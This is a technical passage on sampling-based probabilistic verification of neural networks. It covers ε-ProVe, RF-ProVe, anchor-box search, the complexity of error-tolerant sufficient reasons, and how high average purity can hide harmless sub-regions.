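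Reusing samples is riskier. If an algorithm draws some points and then picks a box that avoids all the harmless ones, the lack of harmless points in the box is no longer evidence that it is pure. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2024) report in *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations* that boxes chosen this way in high dimensions almost always have a purity close to zero. There are always large gaps between the samples, and the algorithm places the box in one of them. Testing the box on fresh samples, drawn after it is chosen, avoids this problem.

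### ε-ProVe

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, replaced the complete verifier in the halving method with random samples. Their algorithm, ε-ProVe, starts with the whole input space and repeats three steps:

1. Take an unsettled box and run the network on n random inputs from it.
2. If all n outputs meet the requirement, store the box as safe. If none do, store it as unsafe.
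3. Otherwise cut the box in two and return both parts to the list, unless the box has reached the smallest permitted size.

Their experiments collect the safe boxes, but they note that the method works for unsafe ones too.

The samples also help decide where to cut. The best rule tested picks the coordinate and position that best separate safe samples from unsafe ones. On one ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network, this rule produced 2,462 safe boxes in 27 seconds. Picking the coordinate at random and cutting at the median safe sample produced 22,853 boxes and took over four minutes.

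| Network | Inputs | Safe boxes | Share of space in them | True or estimated safe share | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small test network | 2 | 335 | 78.50% | 79.1% (exact) | 0.4 s |
| Another small network | 2 | 251 | 43.69% | 44.46% (exact) | 0.3 s |
| Robot navigation | 22 | 545 | 64.72% | 67.59% (estimate) | 61 s |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 2,462 | 97.47% | 99.25% (estimate) | 27 s |

Exact counting took more than three hours on each of the two small networks. Estimating from a million random inputs took under a second, but the estimates don't show where the safe inputs are.

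Marzari and colleagues used 3,500 samples per box, for R = 0.995 and an overall confidence of 99.9%. Their theorem corrects only for the number of boxes returned, although the boxes that ε-ProVe cut could also have passed by chance. Taking 4,006 samples per box would maintain 99.9% confidence across all the boxes, since they allow at most 18 successive cuts and therefore at most 524,287 boxes.

They also ran an exact counter on all 252 boxes that ε-ProVe returned for a third small network. In 250 of them it found no violations, and in the other two the violation rates were 0.031% and 0.049%. Both are far below the 0.5% that R = 0.995 allows. (The paper gives this limit as 0.05%, which is a slip.)

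The same theorem also guarantees that the boxes cover a certain share of the safe set, but the conditions for this depend heavily on the number of inputs. For d inputs scaled to run from 0 to 1 and a smallest side of h, the theorem requires R > 1 − h^d. The safe set must also be divisible into boxes with sides of at least 3h. For ACAS Xu, with five inputs and R = 0.995, h would have to be more than 0.34, so those boxes would be wider than the whole input range. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the good coverage in the table. With h = 0.1, even a single test would need about 690,000 samples.

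### RF-ProVe

Repeated cutting can break a large region into many small boxes. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* introduces RF-ProVe, which uses many different divisions of the same space. A region that one division splits may stay whole in another.

RF-ProVe gets these divisions from a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each learn from a different random selection of the data:

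1. Run the network on 20,000 random inputs and record which have the wanted output.
2. Train the trees to separate the two kinds of input. Each tree makes at most five successive cuts, so each of its final boxes, called leaves, has a short description.
3. Collect the leaves that contain only wanted samples.
4. If a leaf already contains n such samples, accept it. Otherwise draw n new inputs from the leaf and accept it only if all of them have the wanted output.
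5. Remove duplicate boxes, and stop once the accepted boxes cover enough of the wanted set.

The tests compared RF-ProVe with ε-ProVe and with PREMAP, which proves that its pieces contain no errors. Each cell gives the number of pieces, the estimated coverage and the time.

| Task | Target | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (VCAS) | 90% | 15; 90.8%; 13 s | 122; 90.5%; 0.7 s | 15; 90.5%; 0.3 s |
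| Balancing a pole | 75% | 66; 75.5%; 32 s | 72; 76.5%; 2 s | 22; 76.8%; 4.5 s |
| Landing a spacecraft | 75% | 97; 75.1%; 85 s | 440; 76.5%; 12 s | 42; 75.6%; 59 s |
| Aircraft joining a formation | 90% | 1,002; 78.7%; 656 s | 4,929; 85.0%; 260 s | 136; 90.1%; 66 s |

RF-ProVe's boxes contained at most 0.3% wrong inputs, within the permitted 0.5%. Without the new samples in step 4, the error rose to 3.5% on the landing task and 3.4% on the formation task.

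But Wilks's bound doesn't cover the leaves that RF-ProVe accepts without new samples, because the tree's cuts were chosen to keep harmless training samples out of them. Testing every leaf on new samples would make the bound apply to all of them. The 99.9% confidence also applies to each leaf separately. The paper considers forests with up to 32,000 candidate leaves, and being 99.9% confident about all of them together would take 3,448 new samples per leaf instead of 1,379.

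Like PREMAP, RF-ProVe can't work when adversarial inputs are so rare that its random samples include none. The tests left out image datasets, partly because PREMAP and ε-ProVe already struggled with the formation task.

### Large boxes around a chosen input

ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe try to cover a whole set. Havasi and colleagues look for a single box of the greatest volume around a given input, which is much closer to finding the largest adversarial region. They call it an anchor box. Their aim is to find out where a simple model, such as a linear one, gives nearly the same predictions as a complicated model. The algorithm only needs a yes-or-no answer at each input, so "the two models agree" could be replaced with "the input is adversarial".

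They first prove that no algorithm can reliably find such a box from a moderate number of samples. In a small example, a network takes four numbers between 0 and 1, and an input counts as good if at most one of them is 0.1 or more. The largest good box that contains the origin has one side of length 1 and three of length 0.1, so its volume is 0.001. If one secret pair of coordinates may also both be 0.1 or more, as long as the other two stay at or below 0.1, the largest good box has volume 0.01. Each run of the network can test only one of the six possible pairs.

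With D inputs, the secret is a set of D/2 coordinates. There are 252 such sets for 10 inputs and about 155 million for 30. An algorithm that has not found the right one can only return a box with a tenth of the volume, and replacing 0.1 with a smaller number makes the loss as large as we like. This result doesn't depend on P ≠ NP, but it applies only to algorithms that run the network without examining its weights. The proof is for a purity of 100%, although Havasi and colleagues expect similar difficulty at lower purities.

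#### Building the box a few coordinates at a time

The practical algorithm first finds an interval for each coordinate separately, keeping the others fixed at the anchor input's values. It then merges groups of coordinates and searches each combined space only within the intervals it has already found. In the diamond, with the origin as the anchor, each coordinate alone can run from −1 to 1, so the algorithm looks for a two-dimensional box only within the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1].

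Each merge adds coordinates gradually and repeats these steps:

1. Sample the restricted space until there are N good points, along with any bad ones found on the way.
2. Search for the box around the anchor that contains the most good points and no bad ones. Stop after a fixed amount of searching and keep the best box so far.
3. Extend the box's sides until they meet bad points or the limits of the space.
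4. Test the box on new samples. If any are bad, add them to the known bad points and return to step 2.

Later tests use smaller values of δ so that all the values add up to the permitted total. For a purity of 99% and a total δ of 0.01, the first test needs about 510 samples and the thousandth about 1,650.

The restriction assumes that the best box for many coordinates fits inside the best boxes for fewer coordinates. When this is false, the final box still passes the purity test but may be smaller than it could be.

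Havasi and colleagues compared the algorithm with greedy growth, which extends one side at a time as long as the box passes the test. The table gives results for ReLU networks with 100 hidden units, averaged on a logarithmic scale over 20 anchor inputs.

| Data | Features | Volume, greedy | Volume, anchor box | Network runs, greedy | Network runs, anchor box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 4 | 10^1.2 | 10^1.6 | 188,000 | 17,000 |
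| Diabetes | 10 | 10^2.3 | 10^4.9 | 516,000 | 55,000 |
| Wine | 13 | 10^3.3 | 10^6.6 | 683,000 | 95,000 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 10^4.0 | 10^18.8 | 1.6 million | 269,000 |

The advantage grows quickly with the number of features, which fits the earlier evidence that greedy growth gets stuck in poor shapes.

They also tested a case with a known answer, a diamond in half of the features with the other half irrelevant. With 30 features, the largest box with 100% purity has volume 10^22.2. The algorithm's best setting reached 10^23.9 on average, about 50 times as large, by allowing a small share of error.

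Havasi and colleagues give the optimum for 99% purity as 10^33.6, but this can't be right, because the whole set of good inputs has a volume of only about 10^27.7. If the sides are equal in the 15 features that matter, the best box has a volume of about 10^24.7, and the algorithm came within a factor of about seven of that. Part of the gap comes from the strict test, since accepted boxes were usually about 99.99% pure.

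### Why the relaxed problem looks harder

Allowing errors seems to make the problem harder in theory, although it makes each check easy in practice. In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) studied sufficient reasons with errors. They asked whether fixing some set of at most k features of a Boolean input keeps the class the same with probability at least R when the other features are chosen at random. This amounts to looking for a large subcube with purity at least R.

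They proved that the question is NP^PP-complete for every R that is at least 1/2 and less than 1. PP is the class of questions about whether more than half of all cases satisfy a condition. NP^PP contains the problems that an NP search could solve if it had instant answers to PP questions. It includes all of Sigma-2, the class that contains the error-free version of the problem. Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) extended the hardness result to ReLU networks in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*.

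The extra difficulty comes from the exact threshold. With 100 free features, a subcube has about 10^30 points, and changing the class of a single point can move the subcube's purity from exactly R to just below R. An exact check has to detect this difference, which is too small for sampling to detect.

Wäldchen and colleagues therefore introduced a gap γ. A set of fixed features must pass if its purity is at least R and fail if its purity is below R − γ, while either result is acceptable in between. The check then takes 2 ln 3/γ² samples and is correct with probability at least 2/3. For γ = 0.01, that is 21,973 samples. Repeating the check makes errors as rare as desired. Wilks's test also has a gap, because a box with purity between R and 1 may pass or fail.

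With the gap, the problem drops to NP^BPP, where BPP is the class of problems that efficient randomised algorithms can solve. Many researchers believe that randomness doesn't help efficient algorithms in any essential way, in which case NP^BPP equals NP. Sampling therefore removes the difficulty of checking a candidate, but choosing the candidate is still hard.

#### Choosing remains hard to approximate

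Wäldchen and colleagues proved that, even with the gap, no efficient algorithm can approximate the smallest number of fixed features within a factor of d^(1−α), where d is the total number of features, for any α > 0, unless P equals NP. Fixing all d features is always within a factor of d, so almost no useful guarantee is possible. Bassan and colleagues state the same limit for ReLU networks.

The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a logic formula. We replace each variable with a group of q new ones and treat the group as true only if all its members are true, so a group whose members are random is almost always false. We can then set an original variable to true by fixing its whole group at 1, or to false by leaving the group random.

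The new function is true if the formula holds or if every variable in a separate, very long list is true. The original input sets every variable to true. If the formula has a solution, fixing the groups that should be true is enough to keep the function true with high probability. If it has no solution, only the long list can make the function true, so almost all of the list has to be fixed.

For a formula with 100 variables and R = 0.995, groups of 15 are enough. If the formula has a solution, fixing at most 1,500 features is enough, whereas if it has none and the list has a million entries, nearly all of those entries must be fixed. Even a very rough approximation would therefore tell the two cases apart.

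Allowing errors also removes a property that made greedy growth reliable, which is that every box inside an adversarial box is adversarial. A box of high purity can contain a box of low purity. In the diamond, the box [−0.6, 0.6] × [−0.6, 0.6] has a purity of about 94%, but its corner [0.5, 0.6] × [0.5, 0.6] contains no adversarial inputs. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) reports a related result for decision trees, where an efficient algorithm can find an error-free sufficient reason from which no feature can be dropped, but the same task is NP-hard when errors are allowed.

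### What a high average can hide

Dimitrov and colleagues used sampling to build 24 box-shaped regions of rotated, scaled and sheared digits. They enlarged each box by gradient ascent while keeping its purity, the share of samples that were adversarial, high, and accepted it if that share was at least 90%. The average purity was 95.5%, yet in 14 of the regions the corner nearest the original image was mostly or entirely harmless.

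The corner makes up 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%, of the region's volume, so an entirely harmless corner lowers the region's purity by only 0.1 percentage points. A region with a purity of 99.5% could contain five such corners.

These 24 regions don't directly test a guarantee of 99.5%, because a region with 95.5% purity would almost certainly fail Wilks's test at that level. But a stricter threshold wouldn't reliably solve the problem. If everything outside the harmless corner were adversarial, the region's purity would be 99.9%. All 1,379 random samples would then miss the corner with probability 0.999^1379, or about 25%, in which case the test would correctly accept the region.

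With more input dimensions, sampling can miss much wider harmless parts of a region. In 784 dimensions, a sub-box with sides 99% as long as the region's has only 0.04% of the region's volume, so the region could have a purity of 99.5% even if every input in that sub-box were harmless.

*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) states that guarantees based on Wilks's bound cover only a chosen fraction of the inputs. It uses extreme value theory, the statistics of very high and very low values, to estimate how far the lowest sampled value could be from the true minimum. Unlike Wilks's bound, such estimates generally need assumptions about how values behave near the minimum. These assumptions could fail if the margin has a narrow dip that no sample hits.

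If one part of a region matters more than the rest, the simplest remedy is to test it separately. For the corner nearest the original image, this takes another 1,379 samples, or slightly more to keep the overall confidence at 99.9%. With three parameters, we could divide the region into 1,000 sub-boxes and test each one with 2,757 samples, which takes about 2.8 million runs of the network. Dividing a 784-pixel box the same way would produce 10^784 sub-boxes, which is far too many to test.
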